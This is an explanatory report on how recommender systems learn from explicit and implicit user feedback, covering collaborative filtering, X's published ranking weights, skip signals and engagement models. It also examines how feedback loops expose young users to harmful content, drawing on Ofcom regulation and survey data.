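# User Feedback and Behavioural Tracking in Recommender Systems, and the Protection of Young Users

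## What recommender systems are and the two kinds of signal they learn from

A recommender system is software that chooses which items a person sees and in what order, usually by predicting how that person will respond to each one. Shops, music services and news sites use recommender systems. On social media, they fill the personalised feed, the endless series of posts or videos people see when they open TikTok, Instagram or YouTube. Older social feeds mostly showed posts from accounts the user followed, but a feed like TikTok's "For You" page consists largely of posts by strangers, so the software needs other evidence of what each person might want.

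People supply that evidence in two ways. Explicit feedback is a signal a user gives on purpose to state a preference, such as a rating, a survey answer, a choice of topics or a press of "not interested". Implicit feedback is a signal the platform infers from ordinary use, such as watch time, pauses, clicks, skips and searches. The difference matters for young users because the two signals can conflict. A fourteen-year-old who stares at a distressing video for thirty seconds generates the same watch time as one who enjoys it for thirty seconds.

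### How a platform assembles a feed

Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, defines a content recommender system in its *Protection of Children Code of Practice for user-to-user services* as an algorithm that ranks "an identified pool of content" from many users. (The text is a draft consolidated version, whose pending amendments concern crisis response.) A large platform holds too many posts to examine each one whenever somebody opens the app, so a fast and fairly crude search first gathers a pool of perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand candidates, such as recent posts from accounts the user follows, posts resembling ones the user finished, and posts that are popular in the user's country.

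A slower model then predicts how the user would respond to each candidate. Ofcom lists the information this model may use: likes, views and shares, the user's own viewing history, profile details such as age and location, the likes of people with similar histories, and popularity. Some of this information is not feedback from the user. Popularity, for example, requires none, so the system can use it to fill a new account's feed.

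The system combines the predictions into a score for each candidate, using a formula that differs between platforms, and ranks the candidates by score. When the predicted responses are actions such as watching, liking, sharing and commenting, this is usually called engagement-based ranking.

The platform then applies some final rules. In *You Don't Bring Me Flowers*, De Toni, Purificato and colleagues (2025) formalise the last two steps, ranking and filtering. A ranker gives each item I a score f(U, I) for user U. A filter keeps only the items whose score is at or above a threshold λ, and the feed shows the k highest-ranked items that remain, where k is the number of available slots. The filter can use a different score from the ranker, and the platform can add other rules at this step, for instance to remove videos the user has already seen or material unsuitable for a minor. De Toni and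 colleagues concentrate on this step because changing a threshold is much easier than retraining a ranker, which is also a reason to expect safety measures to cluster at the end of the process.

As the user scrolls, the platform records which posts appeared, how long each stayed on the screen, and what the user tapped. Engineers use these records to retrain the models, and on some services new activity changes the feed within minutes. The weakness of this loop is that the platform records responses only to posts that the system showed. If a feed has been full of diet videos, the platform has plenty of data on how the user responds to them but none on the astronomy videos that never appeared.

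Behavioural tracking is the wider practice of recording what people do, both inside and outside an app, to infer their interests or traits. A shop or a news site can embed a small piece of code supplied by a platform. The code reports the visit to the platform, which can match it to an account. Companies use such data mainly to target advertising, and outsiders can't easily tell how much it shapes an ordinary feed. Users can notice what they do inside an app, but few know what other websites pass on about them. Automated use of records from inside or outside the app to evaluate or predict a person's interests, behaviour or characteristics counts as profiling.

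### Ordinary behaviour as a deliberate signal

Many users know that their feed reacts to what they do, and they act accordingly. Li, Kuo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit*, interviewed 34 adults about this between December 2022 and April 2023, recruiting them through screening surveys and personal referrals. Twenty-five were aged 18 to 25; 29 used Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and 24 used Xiaohongshu, a picture and video app known in English as RedNote. The interviews lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The researchers coded the transcripts for behaviours and their purposes, then counted how many participants linked each behaviour to each purpose.

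They found 28 behaviours and could not sort them all into explicit and implicit feedback, so they divided implicit feedback by whether it was intentional. "Intentional implicit feedback" is ordinary behaviour that a user performs expecting the platform to treat it as a signal.

| Type of feedback | Behaviours found | Most often mentioned | Instances aimed at customising the feed |
|---|---|---|---|
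| Explicit | 6 | Marking a post "not interested" (21 people) | 31 of 35 |
| Intentional implicit | 9 | Ignoring or swiping past a post (20 people) | 44 of 58 |
| Unintentional implicit | 13 | Sharing a post with friends (23 people) | 5 of 105 |

One man who had taken up snowboarding, and whose feed already reflected his interest in badminton, gave intentional implicit feedback by spending longer on snowboarding videos. Someone who sends a funny clip to a friend usually isn't thinking about the feed, but the platform can still count the share. Another participant talked loudly about certain topics near the phone so that the app would overhear. Li and colleagues report the participant's belief that the app could overhear, but they did not test whether any app listens.

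Several actions, including searching, following an account and liking a post, appear on both implicit lists because people do them sometimes to steer the feed and sometimes for other reasons. Nineteen people searched to steer the feed, and 21 searched to find something. The log records the same event either way, which leads to mistakes. One participant who had searched many times for the anime series "Haikyuu!!" kept seeing its merchandise even after she moved on to another series and searched for that. Li and colleagues class likes as implicit because people mostly press the button out of appreciation, but it would be just as reasonable to call a deliberate press explicit.

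People chose different signals for different purposes. When they wanted more variety, 24 of 29 instances were intentional implicit feedback, most often a new search. When they wanted to get rid of inappropriate content, 10 of 12 were explicit. These counts are small and come from adults' own accounts, and the researchers had no access to the full set of behaviours that the platforms use. Still, they suggest that people use explicit feedback when something upsets them. The study included nobody under 18, so it does not show whether children do the same.

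### Plenty of one signal, very little of the other

The most obvious difference between the two kinds of feedback is quantity. De Toni and colleagues analysed a month of activity from 2022 on Kuaishou, another Chinese short-video app. Every video watched produced a watch time, but only about 29% of the sampled users pressed "Do not recommend" or "Report" on even one video. Within that group, the median user watched 4,623 videos in the month, and 60% flagged fewer than one video in every thousand. At that rate, a user who watched the median number of videos would have flagged fewer than five.

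Effort probably explains much of this. On Kuaishou the two buttons take several taps to reach, while a swipe is one movement that the viewer was going to make anyway. Li and colleagues summarise earlier research as finding that giving explicit feedback takes thought, and that the small share of users who provide it tend to be more expressive. A platform that relied on buttons alone would therefore have little data, and the data would over-represent those users.

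What the buttons offer in return is clarity. Explicit feedback can be positive or negative, and the user has said which. Negative feedback is the negative kind: a signal that a user does not want an item or others like it. Implicit signals have no such label, and designers have traditionally read them as positive. Li and colleagues object that this distorts the picture of the user, because people also skip posts, refresh the feed or close the app to show displeasure. (A skip of that sort is implicit negative feedback.)

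Watch time illustrates the problem. De Toni and colleagues found that watch times followed much the same pattern for videos that users flagged and videos that they did not, with one peak near zero and another near the video's full length. In a small group of videos, users watched for half a second on average the first time and did not flag the video. When it appeared again, they watched for nearly eleven seconds on average before or while flagging it. Watch times varied widely around these averages, but a ranker trained to maximise watch time would have counted the longer second viewing as a success.

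Buttons give a clearer signal, but a press does not show the user's reason. Li's participants pressed "not interested" because a post was an advertisement, because it was badly made, or because they had seen many like it. One woman liked fashion posts in general but disliked particular styles, a distinction the button could not record. Others avoided the button for reasons a log would not show. One swiped past instead, worried that if enough people marked a post, it would not reach those who needed it.

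Explicit feedback is mostly better for privacy because users choose what to disclose and when. Implicit feedback accumulates continuously and can reveal things that users never meant to state and may not have noticed. One participant realised that lingering on somebody's profile page had brought related posts into her feed, but most such inferences go unnoticed. Explicit feedback is still personal data, however. A teenager who presses "not interested" on every post about self-harm has told the platform something sensitive, and their protection depends on what the platform does with that information.

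### Unwanted, against the rules, harmful

A user who says "I do not want this" is talking about their own feed. "This breaks the rules" is a complaint about the post, which moderators may remove for everybody if they agree. "This is harmful to me" is about the post's effect on that user, and it can be true even if the post breaks no rule and most viewers would enjoy it.

Services do not usually offer a button for each. De Toni and colleagues note that flagging an item as unwanted and reporting it as harmful are typically separate actions. Ofcom's code makes a similar distinction. A "content restriction tool" lets a user give negative feedback that other users cannot see, and the post or similar posts are then removed from that user's feed or ranked lower in it. A report is a complaint that content is harmful to children. Blocking or muting applies to an account, whatever it posts. However,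 the code allows for a restriction tool that also lets the user indicate that content is harmful to children, and this is the closest to a button for the third message.

People use some of these controls much more than others. Li and colleagues interviewed 34 adults, of whom 21 mentioned "not interested", three mentioned reporting and two mentioned blocking. Interviewees reserved reporting and blocking for content that provoked a strong reaction, so a count of reports will miss much of what people did not want to see. A count of dislikes is also an inadequate measure of harm. De Toni and colleagues criticise studies that treat any rating below three out of five as a sign of unwanted or harmful content, since a low rating may mean only that a film was dull.

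Users can also want content that harms them. A girl with an eating disorder may search for posts about extreme dieting, watch them to the end and save them. Every signal she sends, explicit or implicit, would be positive. No improvement to the "not interested" button would help her, which is why regulators define harm by the content and not by the viewer's response.

### Ofcom's three categories

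British law sorts content harmful to children into three groups, which Ofcom's *Guidance on Content Harmful to Children* (2025) sets out. The most serious group, primary priority content, covers pornography, apart from text-only material, and anything that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide, self-injury or eating disorders. Services must prevent children of any age from encountering it.

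Priority content includes bullying; abuse or incitement to hatred on grounds such as race, religion, sex or disability; and posts that encourage serious violence or depict it in certain graphic or realistic ways. It also includes posts that encourage people to take harmful substances or attempt dangerous stunts. For this content, a service has a duty to protect children in the age groups it judges to be at risk.

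Non-designated content is any other kind of content that is likely enough to do serious harm, and to enough British children, for the law to cover it. Ofcom, the regulator, identifies two such kinds in *The causes and impacts of online harms to children*. Body stigma content discriminates against or stigmatises body types or physical features, and depression content promotes depression, hopelessness and despair. Ofcom bases its reasoning particularly on the effect of seeing a lot of this content. Controls that assess each post separately are poorly suited to preventing that effect, because a child could find each post bearable but a whole evening's feed very bad.

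The boundary may soon change. Ofcom must report on harmful content at least every three years, and it published the first such report, *Report on content harmful to children* (2026), in October. Ofcom recommended adding both kinds to the priority category, according to EconoTimes' *Ofcom Finds No Significant Change in UK Children's Exposure to Harmful Content* (2026). The Secretary of State can amend the lists by regulations under the *Online Safety Act 2023*. In March, a lawyer quoted in *Online Safety Act* (2026), a news article from the law firm Pinsent Masons, had pointed to Ofcom's acknowledgement that it might be too early for significant changes.

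Baker (2026) criticised the idea in a post on the social media server of the Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, quoting a definition of depression content that includes material which "romanticises" despair. The post included Henry Wallis's painting of the dead poet Thomas Chatterton, presumably to suggest how much art such a definition might cover. Baker wrongly calls the proposed status a "priority offence". Priority content is legal to post, and the duties concerning children fall on the services that carry it. The concern about breadth is still fair, because a service has to apply the definition to individual posts.

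## How a system infers preferences from behaviour

A platform logs events, such as when an account searches for a song, opens somebody's profile, or plays a video for eleven seconds and then swipes. None of these events is a direct statement of preference, so engineers have to decide what each one is evidence of and how strong that evidence is. An early method for television used viewing records to set a level of confidence that a household liked a programme. Current social feeds can predict dozens of actions for every post and add the predictions together.

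### Television viewing and the confidence weight

*Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (2008) describes a recommender system that Hu, Koren and Volinsky built for a digital television service. They had no ratings, only records of channel changes from set-top boxes. For each user u and programme i, they computed r, the amount of i that u had watched, measured in full viewings. An r of 0.7 means the user watched 70% of the programme once, and an r of 2 means two complete viewings.

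It would be easy to treat r as a rating, but Hu and colleagues argued against this. Somebody may love a film and watch it once, while watching a merely pleasant series every week. A higher r makes it more certain that the user likes the programme at all, but it doesn't show that they like it more. So they split r into two quantities:

- preference: p = 1 if r is above zero, and p = 0 if r is zero
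- confidence: c = 1 + αr

The constant α sets how fast confidence grows with use, and a value of 40 worked well. At that value, confidence is 1 for a programme the user never watched, 41 after one complete viewing, and 81 after two. The 1 in the formula means that an unwatched programme still counts as very weak evidence of dislike. The evidence is weak because the user may never have heard of the programme. If the system ignored unwatched programmes, it would have only positive examples to learn from.

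The system then gives every user a list of numbers, x, and every programme a list of the same length, y. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers stand for. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives the predicted preference, x·y. Training searches for the lists that minimise this loss:

Σ c(p − x·y)² + λ(Σ‖x‖² + Σ‖y‖²)

The first sum covers every pair of user and programme. For each pair, it squares the gap between the preference and the prediction, then multiplies the result by the confidence. The second part penalises large numbers in the lists, which keeps them from fitting chance patterns in the data, and λ sets the size of that penalty.

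In an invented example, the system predicts 0.3 for a programme the user watched twice. The gap is 0.7, and the loss is 81 × 0.49, or about 39.7. If it predicts 0.7 for a programme the user never watched, the gap is the same but the loss is only 0.49. Training therefore concentrates on explaining what people watched and tolerates high predictions for programmes they did not watch. This tolerance is useful because those are the programmes to recommend.

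The number of user-programme pairs can reach billions. Hu and colleagues handled this by fixing each programme's list of numbers and solving exactly for each user's best list, then fixing the users' lists and solving for the programmes', for about ten rounds. Because most pairs have the same minimal confidence, the calculation can process them in bulk, so the running time grows only in proportion to the number of recorded viewings.

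The researchers tested the method on data from about 300,000 set-top boxes and 17,000 programmes, using four weeks for training and the following week for testing. They left out programmes the user had already watched, because repeats are easy to predict. For each user, the system ranked all the programmes, and the researchers checked how far down the list it had placed those watched in the test week. Random ordering would place them 50% of the way down on average. Ranking by popularity placed them at 16.5%, an older method based on similar programmes at 10.7%, and the new method at 8.4%.

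Splitting r in two accounted for much of the gain. In a version with 100 numbers per list, fitting r directly gave 13.4%, fitting the yes-or-no preference without confidence gave 10.5%, and using both gave 8.6%. (Some boxes had values of r in the hundreds, so for this test confidence grew with the logarithm of r.)

The researchers also had to correct for people who fell asleep with the television on. When a television stayed on one channel for hours, they halved the value of the third programme after the last channel change and reduced that of the fifth by 99%. A feed that plays the next video automatically has a similar problem.

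Hu and colleagues acknowledged that such tests measure how well a system predicts future behaviour, while a recommender system is meant to lead people to things they would not otherwise have found. They doubted that anyone could evaluate how well a system does this without in-depth user studies and surveys. A system can score highly for predicting what people watch even if they later wish they had not watched it.

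### Adding up predicted actions

A social media app records many more kinds of action than a set-top box. The usual approach now is to predict several of them separately and combine the predictions in a weighted sum:

score = Σ weight × P(action)

P(action) is the predicted probability that this user will take that action on this post. The weights are numbers that the company sets.

X, formerly Twitter, publishes much of the code behind its "For You" feed. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that a new version came out on 20 January 2026. In the documentation for a later release, in May, X (2026) lists fifteen actions that the system predicts, including liking, replying, reposting, sharing, clicking, watching a video, dwelling on a post and following its author, as well as pressing "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. A transformer, the type of neural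 network behind chatbots, makes these predictions from the user's history of engagement. X says it has removed every hand-engineered feature and most rules of thumb, so the system relies almost entirely on that history.

X still uses the older idea at the gathering stage. To find posts from accounts the user does not follow, it turns the user's history into one list of numbers and each post into another, then picks the posts whose lists give the highest products with the user's list.

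In August, X also published the weights. Social Media Today reported most of them, drawing on an analysis by Truman Dickerson, a journalist at Business Insider. The figure for viewing time comes from a blog post, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose writer used AI to go through the code.

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Copying the post's link | 20 |
| Replying, quoting or sharing by direct message | about 5 |
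| Following the author | about 4 |
| Reposting | about 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Each second spent on the post | 0.004 |
| Blocking the author | −31 |
| Pressing "not interested" | −43 |
| Muting the author | −59 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

*A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that these weights multiply the predicted probabilities that a given viewer will like or report a post, not the number of likes or reports it has received. People immediately misread the weights, and a claim spread that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5). Reports are very rare, so their weight has to be large to have any effect. With invented probabilities, a one-in-ten chance of a like adds 0.05 to the score, and a one-in-two-thousand chance of a report subtracts 0.117.

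The weight for viewing time is small, but the seconds add up. Thirty predicted seconds add 0.12 to a post's score, as much as a 24% chance of a like. This comparison uses only the published weights. According to the blog post, each term's contribution in practice also depends on how the model scales its predictions. Still, looking at a distressing post for a long time can raise its score even if the viewer doesn't tap anything.

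X then adjusts this sum. It multiplies the score of a second post by the same author by 0.625 and that of a third by about 0.44, so that one prolific account does not fill the feed. It multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow by 0.75. If a post's total is negative, X rescales it to a narrow range just above zero, which ranks it below every post with a positive total. X can also reuse a set of scored posts for up to three minutes, so a user who skips something and refreshes immediately may see no effect.

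The weights reflect the company's view of which actions matter. When Twitter first released its ranking formula in 2023, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* warned that platforms tend to change such weights frequently. Twitter had already updated the file once by then. The figures in the table therefore describe X only as of August 2026. They can't be applied to TikTok or Instagram, where the mix of actions is different.

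A smaller example, with invented numbers, shows how a weighted sum can go wrong. Suppose a feed uses only two predictions, the probability that the user will like a video and the share of the video they will watch, and gives each a weight of 1.

| Video | P(like) | Expected share watched | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Football | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Extreme dieting | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The dieting video ranks first, although the user is less than half as likely to like it. Both predictions for it may be accurate, and the user probably will watch 80% of it. The ranking is a mistake only if watching is a poor sign of what the user wants or of what is good for them. The company could reverse the order by raising the weight on likes above 5, the value at which both videos score 1.00, but that would also reorder the rest of the feed. Researchers have used test accounts to study how often real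 feeds show such videos to children.

### Skips, quick scrolls and half-watched videos

Hu and colleagues gave unwatched programmes very little weight because a viewer might not have known they were on. A feed removes most of that doubt because the platform put the video on the screen, so a swipe after one second is evidence about that particular video. Quick scrolls and low completion, like skips, count as implicit negative feedback.

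Many ranking models ignore skips. They process a user's history as a sequence, much as a language model processes a sentence, and the sequence normally contains only positive events such as clicks, purchases and completed videos. *Beyond Positive Signals* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at the Chinese technology company Tencent, tested the effect of including skips as well.

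If the sequence has 100 places, the method fills 50 with the user's most recent positive events and 50 with the most recent negative ones, then puts all 100 in chronological order. The sequence stays the same length, so processing it takes about as much computation as before. Each entry also needs a label, because otherwise the model cannot distinguish a video the user loved from one they skipped.

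The simplest label adds one fixed adjustment to every negative entry. This is crude, because skipping a diet video says a good deal about the next diet video and almost nothing about a football clip. Cheng and colleagues therefore proposed a second version, which adjusts each entry according to the item the system is about to score:

h′ = h + s(2g − 1) ⊙ e

Here h is the list of numbers for a past item, and e captures how that item relates to the candidate. The sign s is +1 for a positive event and −1 for a negative one. The model learns the gate g, which lies between 0 and 1 and controls the size and direction of the adjustment. The symbol ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. The adjustment is meant to move liked items towards the candidate and skipped items away from it, by an amount that depends on the case.

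The study tested five ranking models on three public datasets, two from the short-video app Kuaishou and one from Tencent's advertising business. It measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Dataset | Users | Recorded interactions | Share counted as positive | Relative gain in AUC |
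|---|---|---|---|---|
| KuaiRec (videos) | 7,176 | 12.5 million | 7.4% | 4.2–5.5% |
| KuaiRand (videos) | 1,000 | 5.1 million | 37.9% | 6.7–9.6% |
| TAAC-2025 (advertisements) | 9.4 million | 174 million | 6.3% | 1.9–2.5% |

All fifteen combinations of model and dataset improved, and most of the gain came from including the skips at all. For one model on KuaiRec, AUC rose from 0.846 to 0.878 with the simple label and to 0.885 with the more elaborate version. The share of positive events in the sequence made little difference as long as it was between 20% and 70%.

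Further tests support the view that skips carry information. When Cheng and colleagues kept the items but assigned the positive and negative labels at random, their model performed much worse than one using positive events alone. When they replaced the skipped items with random ones from the catalogue, it also performed worse than the positive-only model on the two datasets with millions of items. Recent skips were more useful than old ones. Order also mattered, since the model performed worse with separate streams of positive and negative events than with a single mixed sequence, perhaps because a skip followed by a click means something that neither event means alone.

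In the advertising data, people with at most one recorded positive event gained two to four times as much as people with several. A platform can therefore learn something about a person before they click on anything. A child's first few minutes of swiping on a new account may already be informative.

But "negative" has an unusual meaning in some of this research. In KuaiRec, a video counts as positive only if the user watched for at least twice its length, so a video that someone watched once in full and enjoyed counts as negative. The tests also used past logs, and the models predicted engagement of the same sort. Skips helped them do so, which is useful to a platform, but nobody asked the users whether they disliked what they skipped.

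Cheng and colleagues accept that a lack of engagement can reflect inattention or circumstances as well as disinterest. It can also be a tactic. Li and colleagues open their study with an illustrative user who swipes quickly past videos she normally enjoys because she wants more variety.

Skip data has a more serious gap for young users, because it records only the times a user manages to leave a video. A teenager who cannot look away from a video about self-harm produces no skip, so interpreting skips better would not change how the system ranks that video.

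### Why behaviour can mislead

Designers who rank items by users' behaviour usually assume that people's choices show what they want, which economists call revealed preference. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates the problem with a bowl of crisps at a party. A guest eats nearly all of them. The host might conclude that the guest loves crisps and refill the bowl, when the guest is hoping somebody will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would have been the right decision.

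Kleinberg and colleagues' mathematical model divides the user into an impulsive System 1, which reacts to the item on the screen, and a System 2, which looks ahead and weighs the visit against other uses of the time. They treat System 2's preferences as the person's real ones. They also assume that the platform sincerely wants its users to be happy, so any failure comes from misreading behaviour and not from greed.

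The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to System 2 while it is still interested.
- W is the value of doing something else instead.
- q is the probability, after each item, that System 2 is still interested.
- p is the probability that an item makes System 1 go straight on to the next one. The paper calls this moreishness.

A session has two phases. In the first, System 2 is getting something out of the feed, and this lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average. Then System 2 has had enough, but the user can leave only when System 1 lets go, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of those extra items brings no value and costs W in lost time. This gives two formulas:

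- expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the net benefit would be negative, System 2 does not open the app. The next table applies the formulas to invented numbers, with v = 2 and W = 1.

| q | p | Items viewed | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 6 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 19 | 1 |
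| 0.90 | 0.92 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 20 | 20 |

The sessions in the fourth and last rows, of 19 and 20 items, look almost the same in a log, but one user got nearly nothing from the visit and the other got a great deal. A platform that saw sessions lengthen from 10 items to 19 would probably consider the change a success. If it then made the content slightly more moreish, the user would suddenly quit, as in the fifth row. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing a platform can change, sessions are longest exactly where the user's net benefit has fallen to zero.

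Engagement is sometimes a good guide to benefit. The paper shows that maximising engagement comes close to maximising benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. Moreish content can also be better content, in which case benefit rises with engagement up to a point and then falls. Engagement can also mislead for a more mundane reason, because a long series of instructional videos keeps people watching longer than one short video that answers their question.

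The paper does not test this theory on users. The assumption that matters most for children is that System 2 predicts how a visit will go and keeps the user away when it isn't worthwhile. That is a lot to expect even of an adult. If fourteen-year-olds are worse at it, as seems likely, they will quit less often than the model implies and continue to have sessions that aren't worthwhile.

The model also covers only one reason for staying, the pull of one more item. A user may linger on a single video out of interest, shock or distress. Predicted watch time does not distinguish between these reasons, and the weighted sum has no separate term for them.

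Evidence suggests something similar happens with anger. Ziv Epstein, Michael Bernstein and colleagues surveyed 715 users of X about 19 personal values, such as humility and hedonism, then compared each person's answers with the posts in their "Following" and "For You" feeds. *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), reports that the "For You" feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to people responding to what provokes them, which the platform treats as a wish for more. X's published weights are consistent with this explanation, since a furious reply gets the same weight as a friendly one. However, a post that conflicts with somebody's values may be worth reading, and people sometimes argue because they enjoy it.

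### The case for behavioural data

Stated preferences have problems too. A person who tells a survey that they want documentaries may be describing who they would like to be, and after a long day they may reasonably prefer a comedy. Kleinberg and colleagues side with the reflective self by assumption, which is sensible for crisps but less obviously right for comedies. Epstein and Bernstein's team built a browser extension that reorders a feed by the values users state, and Epstein says that it is no cure-all and could produce feeds that do little more than echo people's tastes. (Experiments with ranking by stated preference have had mixed aims, and the values approach is only one of them.)

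Stated preferences are also incomplete. Ticking "football" does not help a system choose among ten thousand football clips, and few people could describe in advance the tone, length and level of detail they like. People also can't ask for a subject they have never heard of. A system can infer some of this detail from a log of what a user watched and skipped, without asking any questions.

Behavioural data is plentiful and needs no effort from the user. Kleinberg and colleagues say that satisfaction surveys produce orders of magnitude less data than observing users does. A platform can also use behavioural records to estimate other things about a user, including age.

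Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to check whether behaviour is a trustworthy guide for a given kind of content. A platform has too few survey answers to rank every post, but it may have enough for this check. It could ask people how they felt about the session they had just finished, then compare their answers with the session's length. If satisfaction keeps rising with length, engagement is probably a reasonable target. If satisfaction rises and then falls, the content is likely to be both valuable and moreish, and the platform might help people to stop, for example by reminding them to take a break. It could also ask how long people had meant to stay and treat any extra time as a rough measure of moreishness.

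Such a check can miss harmful content because it works on averages. Kleinberg and colleagues remark in a footnote that the conflict between the two selves differs from person to person, and that nuts are a problem only for some people. Most viewers of dieting videos may come away satisfied, and the average would then look good even if the same videos were making a small number of teenagers ill.

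## How recommended feeds expose young people to harmful content

A child's feed can fill with harmful posts even if the child never asks for them and nobody at the company wants it to happen. All it takes is a ranking system that learns from behaviour, working in a loop:

1. A harmful post gets past moderation, or breaks no rule, and joins the pool of candidates.
2. The post appears in the feed of a young user, who stops scrolling to look.
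3. The platform logs the pause, and the ranking model counts it as interest.
4. Similar posts score higher and take up more of the feed.
5. The user's reactions to those posts go into the log, and the process returns to step 3.

### How one post becomes many

Harmful posts often get through because no rule forbids them. Researchers at Meta, which owns Instagram, examined "sensitive" posts that the company believed might be unsuitable for teenagers. Meta's existing screening tools missed 98.5% of them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Instagram Shows More ‘Eating Disorder Adjacent’ Content to Vulnerable Teens*, a Reuters story from October 2025. Meta had designed those tools to find rule violations, so the figure mainly shows how much worrying material the rules allow. Moderation can also depend on language. Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025) found in *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit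 Youth Safety on TikTok* that TikTok sometimes blocked English searches such as "alcohol" on teenagers' accounts but still returned videos for the Italian "alcol".

Popular posts can fill the feed of a new account, and harmful posts can be very popular. TikTok recommended many such posts to the test accounts in the Molly Rose Foundation's *Pervasive-by-design* (2025). They had more than 226,000 likes on average, and 9% had at least a million. (The foundation is a British suicide prevention charity named after Molly Russell, who died in 2017.)

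EDRi's *TikTok's 'For You' feed risks pushing children and young people* summarises a 2023 Amnesty International investigation in which Luis, a 21-year-old student in Manila with bipolar disorder, described the feed as a rabbit hole. He said it starts with a single video that catches your attention, "even if you don't like it".

In *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok*, Baumann, Arora and colleagues (2025) programmed automated accounts to show an interest in gaming, food or both and to watch about 500 videos a day. According to Xue and colleagues' summary, TikTok often amplified matching content within 200 recommendations. They also cite an estimate that the median user watches about 90 videos a day, so 200 would take a little over two days. Gaming and food are harmless subjects, but a ranker that learns from watch time would treat an interest in extreme dieting the same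 way unless the company designed it not to.

An invented example shows how small differences build up. Suppose 2% of a girl's feed is about extreme dieting, and she spends twice as long on each of those videos as on any other. Each day, the platform gives the topic a share of the feed equal to its share of her watch time the day before. If s is today's share, and k is the time she spends on a dieting video divided by the time she spends on another video, tomorrow's share is:

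ks / (ks + 1 − s)

With k = 2, the share rises from 2% to 4% after one day, 14% after three and 57% after six. With k = 1, it stays at 2%, and with k below 1, it shrinks. No actual feed follows this formula, because real rankers use many more signals and platforms can mix in other material. But the formula shows how two children could start with the same feed and have very different ones within a week, just because one finds certain videos harder to leave.

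The feed may also change how users react to later recommendations. The Molly Rose Foundation cites research suggesting that some teenagers treat the amount and type of harmful content in their feeds as a measure of their own mental health. A girl who takes a series of videos about hopelessness as a sign that she is hopeless may well watch the next one for longer.

### One exposure or hundreds

A post that encourages suicide can be dangerous the first time a child sees it, but a sad quotation over a picture of rain is likely to do harm only if the child sees many posts like it. Ofcom's *Children's Register of Risks*, which the regulator expects services to consult when they assess their own risks, therefore includes cumulative harm.

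In a 2026 letter to Ofcom, YouTube wrote that teenagers are more likely than adults to form negative beliefs about themselves when they see messages about idealised standards. The company limits repeated recommendations of several kinds of content, including videos that idealise certain bodies, show social aggression or encourage ridicule. In the dieting example, such a limit would cap the share of dieting videos, even if the girl kept watching them.

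The inquest into Molly Russell's death found that she saw 2,100 posts about suicide, self-harm and depression on Instagram in the six months before she died, or more than eleven a day, LBC reported. The coroner concluded that harmful content on social media had contributed to her death in a "more than minimal" way. A survey asking whether she had seen any such content in the past four weeks would have counted her the same as a child who had seen a single post.

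### What children remember seeing

The main British figures come from a survey of that kind, the Children's Online Safety Tracker, which Ofcom runs twice a year with an online panel of children aged 8 to 17. *Children's Online Experiences* (Ofcom, 2026) compares the results from March to April 2025 with those from November to December 2025. The legal duties to protect children from harmful content came into force between these two periods, on 25 July.

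Secondary school pupils aged 11 to 17 answered the questions about harmful content, 1,396 in the first wave and 1,625 in the second. They read a list of 18 to 20 descriptions of such content, depending on their age, and indicated which kinds they had seen or heard online in the past four weeks. They were not shown the content itself. Ofcom had tested the wording with children and parents.

| Recalled in the past four weeks | March–April 2025 | November–December 2025 |
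|---|---|---|
| Any harmful content (primary priority or priority) | 70% | 73% |
| Any primary priority content | 30% | 31% |
| Bullying content | 58% | 62% |
| Body stigma content | not asked | 41% |
| Depression content | not asked | 24% |
| Anything inappropriate that upset, scared or discomforted them | 29% | 24% |

Ofcom treats 70% and 73% as comparable, and the three-point difference could be due to chance with samples of this size. The headline total leaves out body stigma and depression content, which the survey covered only in the second wave.

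Bullying and hateful content account for much of the total. In the second wave, 51% of children recalled hateful content, 23% eating disorder content and 11% pornography. The figure for suicide content, which the survey raised only with children aged about 12 and over, was 6%. The statement that seven in ten children see harmful content is correct on Ofcom's definition, but it does not mean that seven in ten see suicide videos.

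Far fewer children, 24%, recalled seeing something inappropriate that had upset or scared them or made them uncomfortable. The gap is probably partly because the list reminded children of things they would otherwise have forgotten, and partly because some of the content did not bother them. The 24% figure is down from 29%, which Ofcom suggests may reflect a decline in the worst material, but it warns that children may misremember what they saw or how they felt.

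### How much of it comes from the feed

Ofcom also asked children who recalled harmful content about one particular kind and the service where they had last seen that kind. In the second wave, 852 children answered these questions. Thirty-five per cent had been scrolling their feed when they saw it, compared with 37% in the first wave. Another 21% had seen it in somebody's comments, 13% in an online game, 10% in a group chat and 9% on a livestream. Only 1% had searched for it.

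| Service | Children who recalled harmful content and named this service | Share who met the item on this service while scrolling the feed |
|---|---|---|
| TikTok | 53% | 57% |
| YouTube | 36% | 24% |
| Instagram | 34% | 51% |
| Snapchat | 31% | 32% |

On Facebook, unlike the other large services, children most often encountered the harmful item in comments (37%). Among 11- and 12-year-olds, 28% had been scrolling a feed, compared with 37% of older children, and 22% had been playing a game, compared with 10% of older children. In a pilot with 190 primary school pupils aged 8 to 11, which Ofcom calls indicative only, games were the most common route and feeds accounted for 10%.

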